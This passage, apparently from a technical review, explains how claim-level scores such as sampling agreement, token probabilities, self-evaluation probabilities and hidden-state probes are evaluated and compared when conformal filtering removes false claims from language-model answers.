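Suppose each question asks for one fact. Answers 1, 2 and 3 gave the correct fact before filtering, but only answers 1 and 2 still do afterward.

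| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answers with no false claim left | 3 of 4, 75% |
| Retention | all claims kept | 9 of 20, 45% |
| Power | true claims kept | 8 of 16, 50% |
| False positive rate | false claims kept | 1 of 4, 25% |
| Non-empty rate | answers with at least one claim left | 3 of 4, 75% |
| Non-vacuous factuality | non-empty answers with no false claim | 2 of 3, 67% |
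| Sufficient correctness | filtered answers with enough correct information to answer the question | 2 of 4, 50% |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | the same, among answers that were sufficient before filtering | 2 of 3, 67% |

Chen and colleagues proposed the last four because the older measures said too little about whether the filtered text was still useful.

Retention is the easiest to compute because it requires no labels on the test answers, but it also rises when the filter keeps false claims. Noh and colleagues write it as the share of claims that are true times power, plus the share that are false times the false positive rate. In the example, that is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 45%.

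Published retention figures may also use different averages. Pooling all the claims here gives 45%, while averaging the four answers' percentages, as Rehman and Yeh do, gives 42%. The gap grows when long answers lose more of their text than short ones.

Power counts only true claims, so it measures what readers lose to filtering better than retention does. But both measures treat all claims as equally valuable. In an example from Mohri and Hashimoto, a biography of Katsunosuke Hori gave his birth date and several of his roles, but the filtered version kept only that he is a Japanese actor and voice actor known for his work in anime and video games. A score can gain power by favoring such safe, general statements. Splitting a safe sentence into three claims would raise power further without giving the reader anything new.

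The false positive rate is the share of false claims that survive filtering, while the conformal guarantee is about coverage, the share of answers left with no false claims. Suppose 100 answers contain 100 false claims and 10 of those claims survive. The false positive rate is 10%, but coverage is 90% if the surviving claims are in ten different answers and 99% if they are all in one.

Like AUROC, the Brier score evaluates claim scores directly. It is the average squared difference between each claim's score and its label, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and lower is better. It measures whether scores work as probabilities, which a threshold filter doesn't need. If true claims score 0.9 and false ones 0.1, in equal numbers, the Brier score is 0.01. Halving every claim's score raises the Brier score to about 0.15, but the filter's output stays the same because the calibrated threshold halves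 too.

A score can also achieve a good Brier score without distinguishing between claims. If 95% of claims are true, giving every claim 0.95 yields a Brier score of 0.0475. The Brier score is more relevant when a filtering rule treats scores as probabilities. For a rule that multiplies scores together, Noh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, retention approaches its ideal value as the scores approach the true probabilities.

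The non-empty rate and non-vacuous factuality reveal how much of the coverage comes from empty answers. Rehman and Yeh give the relation between them. If N is the non-empty rate and S is non-vacuous factuality,

coverage = (1 − N) + N × S.

In tests on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, most of the coverage for GPT-6 Luna came from empty answers, which count as covered because they contain no unsupported claims. At the 95% target, 83% of the answers were empty. Of the rest, 89% were free of unsupported claims, up from 65% without filtering.

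Both measures also have weaknesses. An answer counts as non-empty even if it keeps only one trivial claim. Non-vacuous factuality evaluates each score on a different set of answers, the ones that score leaves non-empty, so a score that keeps text only on the easiest questions will look excellent.

Sufficient correctness is closest to what a user wants, but it depends on the quality of the original answer as well as the quality of the filter. If 60% of unfiltered answers contain enough information and the filter preserves it in half of those, sufficient correctness is 30%. The conditional version, which counts only the answers that were sufficient before filtering, is 50%, and it better describes the filter. Chen and colleagues found that the conditional version was always at least as high, as expected when a filter can only delete claims.

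Both versions suit questions with a definite answer better than biographies, where "enough" is a matter of opinion. They also add another judge to the experiment. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to decide whether an answer was sufficient, so that model's mistakes affect the result.

### A fair comparison

A test of two claim scores should change only the scores, keeping the same answers, claims, labels, and split into calibration and test sets. Any other difference can be mistaken for a difference in the quality of the scores. For example, software that breaks answers into finer claims produces more false claims per answer, which raises thresholds, while a lenient labeler accepts doubtful claims, which lowers them. Cheung and colleagues likewise used the same splits for all five of their scores.

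To compare scores, the filtering rule has to stay the same too. Noh and colleagues applied every method to the same set of answers, but their main comparison changed the score and the rule together. Their method combined ratings from three language models with a new filtering rule, while their version of Cherian and colleagues' method took its scores from repeated sampling. The comparison can show which complete system keeps more text, but not how much of the gain comes from the score.

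Retention and power are comparable only at similar coverage. In one of Noh and colleagues' tests on biographies, their method kept 28% of claims at 90% coverage, while Cherian and colleagues' method, which chose a separate error level for each answer, kept 26% at 72% coverage. Tied values can also raise coverage, so a fair test breaks ties the same way for both scores.

The better score can change with α, so the test should include several values of α and report coverage, power and the non-empty rate at each. Chen and colleagues used five coverage targets from 75% to 95%. More values help only if the calibration set is large enough to distinguish them. With 30 calibration answers, targets of 91% and 93% give the same filter because both select the 29th safe threshold. Running a random score and an oracle score on the same data shows how much room there is for improvement.

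The hardest part is deciding whether a difference between scores is real. Many experiments split one small set of answers hundreds of times and average the results. This reduces the effect of any particular split, but it adds no new answers. Rehman and Yeh warn that their 100 splits of 60 questions are not independent repetitions.

Mohri and Hashimoto's 1,000 splits all reuse the same 50 answers, so they aren't independent. If 80% of 50 independent answers are free of errors, the standard error of that share is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points, and reshuffling the answers doesn't reduce it. Treating the splits as independent would mean dividing their spread of about 9 points by √1,000, which gives a misleadingly small standard error of 0.3 points.

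Resampling the answers themselves, a method called the bootstrap, gives a better interval. The analyst draws a new set of answers from the original ones, with replacement, then calibrates and tests both scores on it and records the difference in power. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses a paired bootstrap for AUROC, recomputing both values on the same resampled items each time. Pairing helps because an unusually hard set of answers makes both scores perform worse, and much of that shared variation cancels in the difference. The study also set 0.05 in advance as the smallest difference in AUROC that would count as meaningful.

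To compute an interval for a claim filter, the analyst should resample whole answers instead of single claims, because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. If an answer is drawn twice, both copies must go into the same set, either calibration or test. Otherwise the filter is tested on an answer that was used to calibrate it. Even then, the interval is unreliable when τ is the largest safe threshold in the calibration set, because no resample can contain a false claim that scores higher than those already in the data. Labeling more answers or using a larger α fixes this.

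The test should also report how much power varies between calibration sets, since a developer will usually have only one. In another of Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations, the score had an AUROC of 0.99 and 2% of the items were anomalies. Power averaged 43% across calibration sets of 1,000 items, but the middle 80% of values ranged from about 10% to 70%.

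## How well does agreement across repeated answers identify false claims?

The frequency score measures how consistently a language model repeats a claim when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. It requires no reference text and no access to the model's internal probabilities, so it works for any model that can answer a prompt more than once. Its main weakness is that it gives high scores to errors the model repeats, and high-scoring errors set a conformal filter's threshold.

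### From samples to a score

Mohri and Hashimoto start with an answer that GPT-4 has split into claims. They then sample five more answers to the same prompt from GPT-4 at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves enough randomness in the choice of words for the answers to differ. GPT-4 compares the list of claims with each new answer and marks every claim as supported, contradicted or unrelated. A claim's score is the number of new answers in which it appears.

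Cherian and colleagues use almost the same matching prompt with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but their average, described earlier, counts a contradiction as −1. The two versions therefore differ only when an answer contradicts the claim. (Mohri and Hashimoto's prompt also returns −1 for a contradiction, but they describe their score simply as a count of appearances.)

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, give a general form for scores of this kind:

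s(c) = (1/m) × [η(y₁, c) + … + η(yₘ, c)]

Here y₁, …, yₘ are the sampled answers, and η measures how well one answer agrees with claim c on a scale from 0 to 1. It can come from a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, η can be the probability that the answer implies the claim, or the probability that the answer does not contradict it.

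These choices can change how the claims are ranked. The table shows four claims, each compared with five samples, assuming every comparison gives a clear verdict.

| Claim | Support / omit / contradict | Share supporting | Average of +1, 0, −1 | Share not contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 / 2 / 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 / 0 / 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 / 4 / 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
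| D | 0 / 5 / 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Counting only supporting samples gives A and B the same score, although two samples contradict B. The signed average scores A and B differently but gives B the same score as C, which only one sample mentions. The last column gives D a perfect score even though no sample mentions it.

Mohri and Hashimoto credit the idea to two earlier methods. Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced for reasoning problems, samples several worked solutions and takes the most common final answer. SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), extended this to longer texts by checking each sentence of an answer against fresh samples. Mohri and Hashimoto scored claims instead of sentences and added the calibrated threshold. Bouchard and colleagues found that scoring claims generally works better than scoring sentences, which often contain several claims.

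### Why invented details tend to vary

A fact that appears often in a model's training text usually recurs from one answer to the next. When the training text contains little about a subject, the model still produces a birth date or a medal count, but it may produce a different one each time. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 described Luis Guillermo Rivera as a Colombian high jumper and gave his birth date, a gold medal and a personal best of 2.31 meters. Filtering removed all of these claims and left only a statement that the details were uncertain.

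How well this works depends on how widely the model's guesses are spread. If every fresh answer has the same chance of repeating a false claim, independently of the others, five samples give these results:

| Chance that one answer repeats the false claim | At least three of five repeat it | All five repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% |

An invented birth year with ten equally likely alternatives would be in the first row, and a widespread misconception would be in the last. Drawing more samples doesn't help identify the misconception, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats the claim, and that rate is 90% whether the claim is true or false.

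### Repeated errors and rare truths

Errors repeated across samples do the most damage, because a false claim that all five samples support gets the highest possible score. If the calibration set contains enough of these claims, the filter deletes nearly everything.

In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) measured how well agreement among samples separated right from wrong answers to short questions, which gives some indirect evidence of how common repeated errors are. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.89 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.82 for GPT-4o. On the factual search queries of Natural Questions, it was only 0.75 and 0.69. A plausible explanation is that arithmetic slips lead to many different wrong totals, while models repeat a wrong fact they learned in training. These results are for whole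 short answers, so they don't show how well agreement works on the claims in a biography.

Even when the samples disagree, the score may not favor the true claim. Nan and colleagues asked a model which energy transformations occur when someone turns on a flashlight. Five of ten answers correctly began with the chemical energy in the battery and the other five began with electrical energy, so the true claim and the false one would both score 0.5.

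Repeated answers can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. When Nan and colleagues asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took over that month. Each name is right for part of the year, but neither would get full support. They tested this more widely by having a second model label uncertain questions as ambiguous, as revealing a gap in knowledge, or as both. They then clarified the questions and sampled again. Disagreement fell sharply for the questions labeled ambiguous but changed little where the model lacked knowledge. A developer could therefore raise the scores of some true claims by clarifying the prompt, without changing the scoring method.

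True claims also score low when they are optional details. If a model mentions a minor award in 30% of its biographies of someone, the award's expected score is 0.3, and there is a 17% chance that none of five samples mentions it. In another of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 listed four people named John Estes, but only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes remained after filtering. If the samples cover only the best-known person with a given name, claims about the others get no support, true or not.

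The matching step adds errors. The matching model may miss a paraphrase, or accept a claim just because the sample is about the same subject. If it misses 10% of genuine mentions, a true claim that appears in all five samples gets a perfect score only 59% of the time. The score also favors vague claims, because precise ones are harder to match. A sample containing "born in 1942" supports a claim about the year of birth but not one about the day.

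### Using the structure among samples

A plain count treats every sampled answer as equally informative. In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) also use the relations among answers. They draw a graph with a node for each answer and each distinct claim, and link each answer to the claims it implies. A claim's number of links, called its degree centrality, is the same as the plain count. Other centrality measures also use the rest of the graph.

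Closeness centrality worked best for them. It is higher when a node is fewer steps from the other nodes. In a small example of what it adds, answers 1, 2 and 3 all contain claim P, and answers 3 and 4 both contain claim Q. Claim X appears only in answer 1, and claim Y only in answer 4.

X and Y each have one supporting answer out of four, so both get a frequency score of 0.25. But X is an average of 3.4 steps from the other nodes, while Y is 3.7. Closeness, the reciprocal of the average distance, is 0.29 for X and 0.27 for Y. X ranks higher because it comes from an answer that shares a claim with two others, while Y comes from an answer less closely connected to the others, perhaps one that confused the subject with somebody else.

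In tests with models such as GPT-4 on questions about people and other entities, closeness raised AUPRC by an average of 6.8% over existing methods. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots the share of kept claims that are true against the share of true claims that are kept. The gain is relative, so an AUPRC of 0.80 would rise to about 0.85.

Jiang and colleagues also built new answers from the best-scoring claims. With the threshold set so that 95% of kept claims were true, these answers contained 70% more true claims than answers from the comparison methods. Part of that gain comes from selecting claims from several sampled answers instead of just one. The 95% applies to individual claims, so the share of error-free answers could be much lower.

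Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, use a similar graph but arrange its nodes into a tree of nested clusters. They choose the tree that minimizes structural entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty remains about a random walk on the graph once the clusters are known. A claim's uncertainty is the sum of the entropy terms on the path from the top of the tree to that claim. They say uncertainty is low for claims in the densely connected core and high for those at the periphery.

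The test used 7,407 claims by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, with ten samples per prompt and GPT-5-mini as the matching model. On average, 28% of DeepSeek's claims and 25% of Gemini's were false. The table gives the AUROC for SeSE, SelfCheckGPT and discrete semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

| Model and dataset | SelfCheckGPT | Discrete semantic entropy | SeSE |
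|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, FActScore | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, PopQA | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, FActScore | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, PopQA | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

SeSE outperforms semantic entropy by 0.01 to 0.06, and the comparison doesn't include closeness centrality. Performance was best with nine or ten samples. Adding more did not always help, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to unlikely, irrelevant content in the extra samples.

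Bouchard and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about such refinements. They compared several families of scores within one framework, on several models and datasets, including 400 new questions about science and geography. Averaging how strongly the samples imply each claim did at least as well as the more complex methods, which included closeness and four other graph measures but not SeSE.

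This is hard to reconcile with SelfCheckGPT's weak results in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The studies used different models and questions, and details such as how a score treats omissions may matter as much as the graph does. Perhaps the simple average does well because it uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, so it already separates many claims that a count would leave tied. On this evidence, plain support is the sensible starting point, and a graph measure is worth using only if it does better on the developer's own data.

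### What sampling costs

Mohri and Hashimoto's version takes ten extra model calls per answer, five to write the samples and five to match claims against them. Cherian and colleagues cite the number of queries as a reason to look for scores that need fewer. Jiang and colleagues' graph measures need even more computation, because they also require splitting the sampled answers into claims, merging the lists and checking the merged claims against every sample.

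Noh and colleagues timed several methods on biographies with Llama-3.3-70B. SelfCheckGPT took 3.25 seconds per biography, compared with 1.20 seconds for a single query asking the model to state its confidence. A version of FactSelfCheck, which builds a graph of facts from the samples, took 19.30 seconds. For 500 biographies, including calibration, Cherian and colleagues' sampling-based method took about 27 minutes and Noh and colleagues' own method took about 10. Using another provider or running more samples in parallel would change these times, but parallel sampling doesn't reduce the amount of text the models have to process.

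### Cutting the score at 0.5

Noh and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT and two versions of FactSelfCheck on medical answers and biographies, keeping every claim that scored at least 0.5 without calibrating the threshold. They also calibrated a single threshold on frequency scores for a 90% target, and the last row of the table shows the result.

| Method | Medical: coverage | Medical: claims kept | Biographies: coverage | Biographies: claims kept |
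|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, cut at 0.5 | 56% | 97% | 12% | 97% |
| FactSelfCheck with text, cut at 0.5 | 63% | 85% | 33% | 77% |
| FactSelfCheck with graph, cut at 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 37% | 70% |
| Frequency score, calibrated for 90% | 90% | 2% | 90% | 1% |

With SelfCheckGPT, the same cutoff left 56% of medical answers error-free but only 12% of biographies. Length explains some of the gap, since the medical answers averaged 17 claims and the biographies 27. If 8% of kept claims were false, independently of one another, only about 11% of biographies with 26 kept claims would be error-free. A cutoff that looks reasonable for single claims can therefore leave at least one error in most answers.

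In these tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the original answers and Llama-3.3-70B wrote the samples for SelfCheckGPT and FactSelfCheck, so the tests measure agreement between two models rather than a model's agreement with itself. The second model might not repeat the first one's errors, but it may also leave out true details that the first one included.

Calibration corrected the coverage but removed nearly all the claims. Even at an 80% target, Noh and colleagues' frequency score kept only 6% of the medical claims and 2% of the claims in biographies. Mohri and Hashimoto kept around half the claims in GPT-4's biographies at about that coverage. The gap may be partly due to differences between the studies. Noh and colleagues used biographies from a weaker model and had GPT-3.5-Turbo label the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia passages, while Mohri and Hashimoto checked theirs by hand. Ties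 may also have contributed, because the frequency score has few possible values.

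## What do token probabilities and hidden states reveal about a claim?

The frequency score needs extra answers to see which claims a model repeats. But even when writing a single answer, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It derives these probabilities from internal vectors called hidden states. Scores built from the probabilities or the hidden states take far more values than a count of five samples, so they tie less often, and some need almost no extra computation.

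### The probability of the words

Suppose a claim has n tokens, and the model gave the j-th token probability pⱼ, given the prompt and all the text before it. The log-probability of the wording is the sum

log P(c) = log p₁ + … + log pₙ,

which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. This penalizes length. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and fifteen give 0.21. The length-normalized form divides the sum by n, which turns the product into a geometric mean, so both claims get 0.9.

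Normalizing has a drawback too, because a doubtful word counts for less in a longer claim. If a birth year has probability 0.1 and every other token has probability 1, a three-token claim scores 0.46 and a ten-token claim scores 0.79.

Neither form separates uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about how to phrase it. The following two biographical claims, invented for illustration, each contain one uncertain word.

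| Text so far | Word the model wrote | Other likely words |
|---|---|---|
| Her father was a | physician (0.40) | doctor (0.40), native (0.10), lawyer (0.05), farmer (0.05) |
| She was born in | 1942 (0.50) | Toronto (0.20), 1941 (0.15), 1943 (0.15) |

The model put a total probability of 0.80 on the father being a doctor, but split it between two words for that profession, so the word it used has a probability of only 0.40. The birth year looks more reliable by word probability, at 0.50, even though the model put 0.30 on other birth years.

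Token probabilities also depend on the text that came before. If an answer gives the wrong birth year, a wrong age that matches it can get a high probability later in the answer.

### Grouping words by meaning

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) distinguishes three things a model can be uncertain about when it chooses a word: which fact to mention next, how to phrase it, and what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact itself suggests an error. The paper's claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is meant to remove the other two kinds.

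For each word, the method takes the ten most probable alternatives and substitutes them one at a time. A natural language inference model then compares each new version with the original. An alternative that implies the original counts as the same meaning, and one that contradicts it counts as a rival version of the same fact. An alternative that does neither, such as "Toronto" in place of "1942", drops out because it starts a different claim. The word's score is

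CCP = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradicting)].

In the example, "physician" scores 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, and "1942" scores 0.50/0.80, or 0.63, which reverses their order. The claim's score is the product of its words' scores, with function words such as "the" fixed at 1.

All of these scores are hard to apply in a claim filter because the model assigned its probabilities to the words of the original answer, while the filter works on claims that another model has rewritten. Fadeeva and colleagues prompt a model to list the words in the original sentence that support each claim, then use the probabilities of those words. They found no match for about 5% of claims from Vicuna 13B, an open model from 2023, and left those claims out of the evaluation. A working filter has to handle such claims. Giving them the lowest possible score preserves the guarantee but deletes them whether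 or not they are true.

To test CCP, Fadeeva and colleagues had four models write English biographies of 100 famous people. They labeled about 12,700 claims with FActScore, an automatic tool that checks claims against Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Score | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
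| Length-normalized probability | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Self-evaluation probability | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

CCP outperforms the plain probabilities for every model, so removing uncertainty about wording helps. It adds only 3% to 8% to the time needed to write the biographies and score their claims. But with an AUROC of 0.66, it still ranks many false claims near the top. CCP gave 0.86 to the false claim that Van Gogh was a pastor, and roughly zero to the true claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute.

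Some of the weakness may come from the labels, since FActScore agreed with human annotators on only 77% of the claims the annotators checked. CCP reached 0.78 against human labels for 100 of Vicuna's claims, while the other scores reached 0.65 to 0.69. That sample contained only about 30 false claims, so the exact values are uncertain.

### Asking whether the claim is true

The self-evaluation probability avoids the wording problem because the claim is part of the true-or-false question, and the answer needs only one token no matter how many ways the claim could be phrased.

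Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) developed this approach for whole answers in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and called it P(True). A model asked for the first US president can divide its probability between "Washington" and longer versions of the same answer, so they showed the model a proposed answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False, and measured the probability of "(A)". With their largest model (52 billion parameters), answers that scored above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than answers in general.

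They also found that models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers from smaller models. Adding worked examples to the prompt mostly improved calibration (how closely the probabilities matched the actual rates of correct answers) and improved AUROC less, so a claim filter would gain little from it. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before the question helped substantially on short answers and less on code and mathematics. This combines self-evaluation with agreement across samples, but it again requires the extra computation of sampling.

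In a brief test, models further trained on human preferences gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this by raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the distribution. For a choice between two tokens, this changes 0.99 to 0.86 and 0.90 to 0.71. The correction keeps the claims in the same order, so it would not affect a conformal filter.

### Which probability to read

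A model can put some of its probability on tokens that are neither "Yes" nor "No", such as the first word of an explanation. The normalized form removes this share:

s(c) = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)].

Suppose a model assigns one claim a probability of 0.60 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "No", and another claim 0.80 and 0.20. The second claim has the higher raw probability of "Yes", but normalizing by the total for both answers gives the first claim 0.92 and the second 0.80. On a benchmark of scientific questions, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that unnormalized probabilities partly reflected how well a model had understood the requested answer format, and that normalizing them made them more meaningful as confidence values.

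Another mistake is to score a claim by the probability of whichever token the model returned. In the table, the probabilities of "T" and "F" are assumed to sum to 1.

| Claim | P(T) | Token returned | Probability of the returned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | T | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.60 | T | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.05 | F | 0.95 |

The last column measures how decisive the verdict is, regardless of whether it is true or false. Claim 3, which the model judges false, therefore ties with claim 1 and ranks above claim 2. Cherian and colleagues describe computing their internal-probability score by having the model return T or F for a claim, then exponentiating the log-probability of the returned token. If implemented exactly as described, that score would rank firmly rejected claims among the best. The error guarantee would still hold, but the threshold would have to rise above those claims' scores.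 Using 1 minus the probability whenever the returned token is "F" fixes this.

### What instruction tuning does to the probabilities

Most models people use have been through instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. Müller and colleagues tested how this affects token probabilities in models of up to 120 billion parameters from several developers. They had base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, then compared the letter's probability with the share of correct answers.

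Many of the instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and also put nearly all the probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they lacked the training details to test it.

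In a larger experiment, twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models wrote 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions. Many models gave nearly all their own answers a self-evaluation probability close to 1, and across models these probabilities had no meaningful relation to correctness. CCP scores were close to zero for both right and wrong answers. Only agreement among the final answers of ten samples was well calibrated.

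These results apply only partly to claim filters. CCP collapses mainly because it multiplies token scores over long texts. If every token scores 0.99, the product is 0.00004 for a thousand tokens but still 0.90 for a ten-token claim. Even in a short claim, though, one wrong classification by the inference model can dominate the product, a problem Müller and colleagues also identify.

The self-evaluation result is more worrying because it casts doubt on the order of the scores, which is all a filter needs. Müller and colleagues argue that once the gap between the two answer tokens is this large, the remaining differences in score are mostly noise. Rounding adds to the problem because all claims whose scores round to exactly 1.0 are tied at the top.

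### Hidden states and trained probes

Hidden states might contain information that the output probabilities lose. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, often several thousand of them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from such a vector whether a claim is true. In its simplest form,

s(c) = σ(w · h(c) + b),

where h(c) is a hidden state for the claim, such as the vector at its last token, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The developer fits the weights w and b to labeled claims. Zhao and colleagues included a classifier of this kind, trained on final hidden states, among the methods they compared on short answers.

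A probe needs training labels that are separate from the calibration set. A linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers, trained on 1,000 labeled claims, has more weights than claims, so it can usually fit every label perfectly, including wrong ones. Calibrating on the same answers would then fail in the same way as the memorizing score.

Such a classifier may also transfer poorly to new subjects. Kadavath and colleagues provide some evidence from a related method. They added an output to their 52-billion-parameter model and trained the whole model to predict, through that output, whether it would answer a question correctly. The training labels came from 30 sampled answers to each question. The table compares training on trivia alone with training on the four listed tasks other than GSM8K.

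| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia alone transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to the other tasks. The GSM8K row shows that varied training data can help even on a task it doesn't include.

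This prediction concerns the question, so every claim in a biography would get the same value. It couldn't identify a wrong date in an otherwise correct answer, but it could help a filter compare claims across answers, for instance by lowering the scores of all claims about a person the model has little information about.

### Two internal scores under conformal filtering

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) tested a hidden-state score and a self-evaluation probability inside a conformal filter. Neither score requires training. The models describe images, and a claim is true if the image supports it.

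The hidden-state score is based on earlier findings that a model's internal vectors tend to shift in the last layers when it writes something false. For each token of a claim, the method averages the vectors from the last four layers and, separately, from the eight layers before them. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and takes the mean over the claim's tokens. The other score, called the verification probability, is the normalized probability that the same model answers "Yes" when asked whether the claim is true of the image.

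They compared these with two alternatives. One was the average log-probability of the claim's tokens when the model processes the rewritten claim, which avoids matching it to the original words. The other came from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text fits an image. Across nine combinations of model and task, the AUROC ranges were:

- Verification probability: 0.68 to 0.82
- Token probability: 0.49 to 0.65
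- CLIP: 0.51 to 0.66
- Hidden-state score: 0.49 to 0.58

The hidden-state score was barely better than chance, and its performance depended on the choice of layers. An earlier choice of layers did better in some tests, with an AUROC of 0.63 for one model on documents, but on one captioning test it ranked false claims above true ones more often than not. These results count against this formula, but a trained probe uses the same vectors differently and might do better.

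The guarantee is weaker than the one described so far. It limits the average share of false claims among those kept in an answer, counting empty answers as zero, so an answer can meet the standard and still contain an error. With 400 calibration images, the method picks the lowest threshold at which this average, plus a safety margin of about 0.054, is at most 0.10. After a correction for trying up to 20,000 thresholds, the true average is at most 17% with a probability of at least 90% over calibration sets.

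All the scores stayed within this limit on the test images, so the useful comparison is how much text remained after filtering. The table shows the percentage of answers that ended up empty.

| Task and model | CLIP | Token probability | Hidden-state score | Verification probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, LLaVA-1.5 | 57 | 74 | 64 | 25 |
| Scenes, Phi-3.5-Vision | 65 | 64 | 65 | 23 |
| Scenes, Llama-3.2-Vision | 51 | 64 | 73 | 13 |
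| Scenes, Qwen2.5-VL | 42 | 53 | 61 | 0 |
| Scenes, Qwen3-VL | 30 | 12 | 43 | 0 |
| Detailed captions, LLaVA-1.5 | 61 | 83 | 91 | 78 |
| Detailed captions, Phi-3.5-Vision | 63 | 77 | 88 | 8 |
| Documents, LLaVA-1.5 | 77 | 92 | 94 | 40 |
| Documents, Phi-3.5-Vision | 68 | 88 | 87 | 53 |

Filtering by the verification probability left the fewest empty answers in eight of the nine rows. The exception is LLaVA-1.5 on detailed captions, where it emptied more answers than filtering by CLIP, despite a much better AUROC (0.77 against 0.66). AUROC again poorly predicted what a filter keeps.

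Atabuzzaman and colleagues report the share of empty answers rather than retention, but their other figures give some idea of how much text was lost. On scenes with LLaVA-1.5, filtering by verification probability removed 97% of the false claims, but 59% of the claims it removed were true. It removed about 15% fewer claims than CLIP did. For one picture of a pizza, it correctly removed a claim about an invented person in the background, which scored 0.385. It also removed a claim about a wine glass that was in the picture, because its score of 0.927 was just below the threshold of 0.940. On this task, 91% of filtered answers contained no false claim, but that includes the 25% that were empty. Among answers with any text, 88% (66 of every 75) were error-free.

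These results look much better than the self-evaluation results on biographies, where the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.61. The two settings differ in their models and claims, and also in the information available for the judgment. A vision-language model processes the image again when it checks a claim, so it can compare the two. A model checking a birth date from memory can use only the training that produced the date. If that explains the gap, the verification probability works well largely because the prompt contains evidence, and it should not be expected to work as well in a text-only filter.

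### Which signals closed models provide

The signals need different levels of access to the model.

| Signal | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Probability of the words | The probability of each token in the answer |
| CCP | Probabilities of alternative tokens at every position, and an inference model |
| Self-evaluation probability | Probabilities of the two answer tokens, with one more query per claim |
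| Hidden-state score or probe | The model's internal vectors, which usually means its weights |

CCP can work with only partial access to token probabilities. When Fadeeva and colleagues tested it, OpenAI's interface returned at most five alternatives per token. With Vicuna 13B, going from ten alternatives to five lowered CCP's AUROC by only 0.02, and the benefit of adding alternatives leveled off at eight. A short list is a bigger problem for the normalized self-evaluation probability if "Yes" or "No" is missing from the list.

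If a provider returns no probabilities, a developer can ask the model the yes-or-no question repeatedly and count the answers, or have the model write out its confidence as text. Counting 20 answers is imprecise, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the true probability of a "yes" is 0.9. It also allows only 21 possible scores, so claims can again have tied scores.

An open model can also score the closed model's claims. The error guarantee still holds, but the token probabilities and hidden states then reflect how the open model processes text it didn't write. Fadeeva and colleagues warn that this can differ greatly from the original model's uncertainty. The mismatch matters less for the self-evaluation question, because the open model is acting as a second judge of the claim.

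## Can a model be asked how confident it is in a claim?

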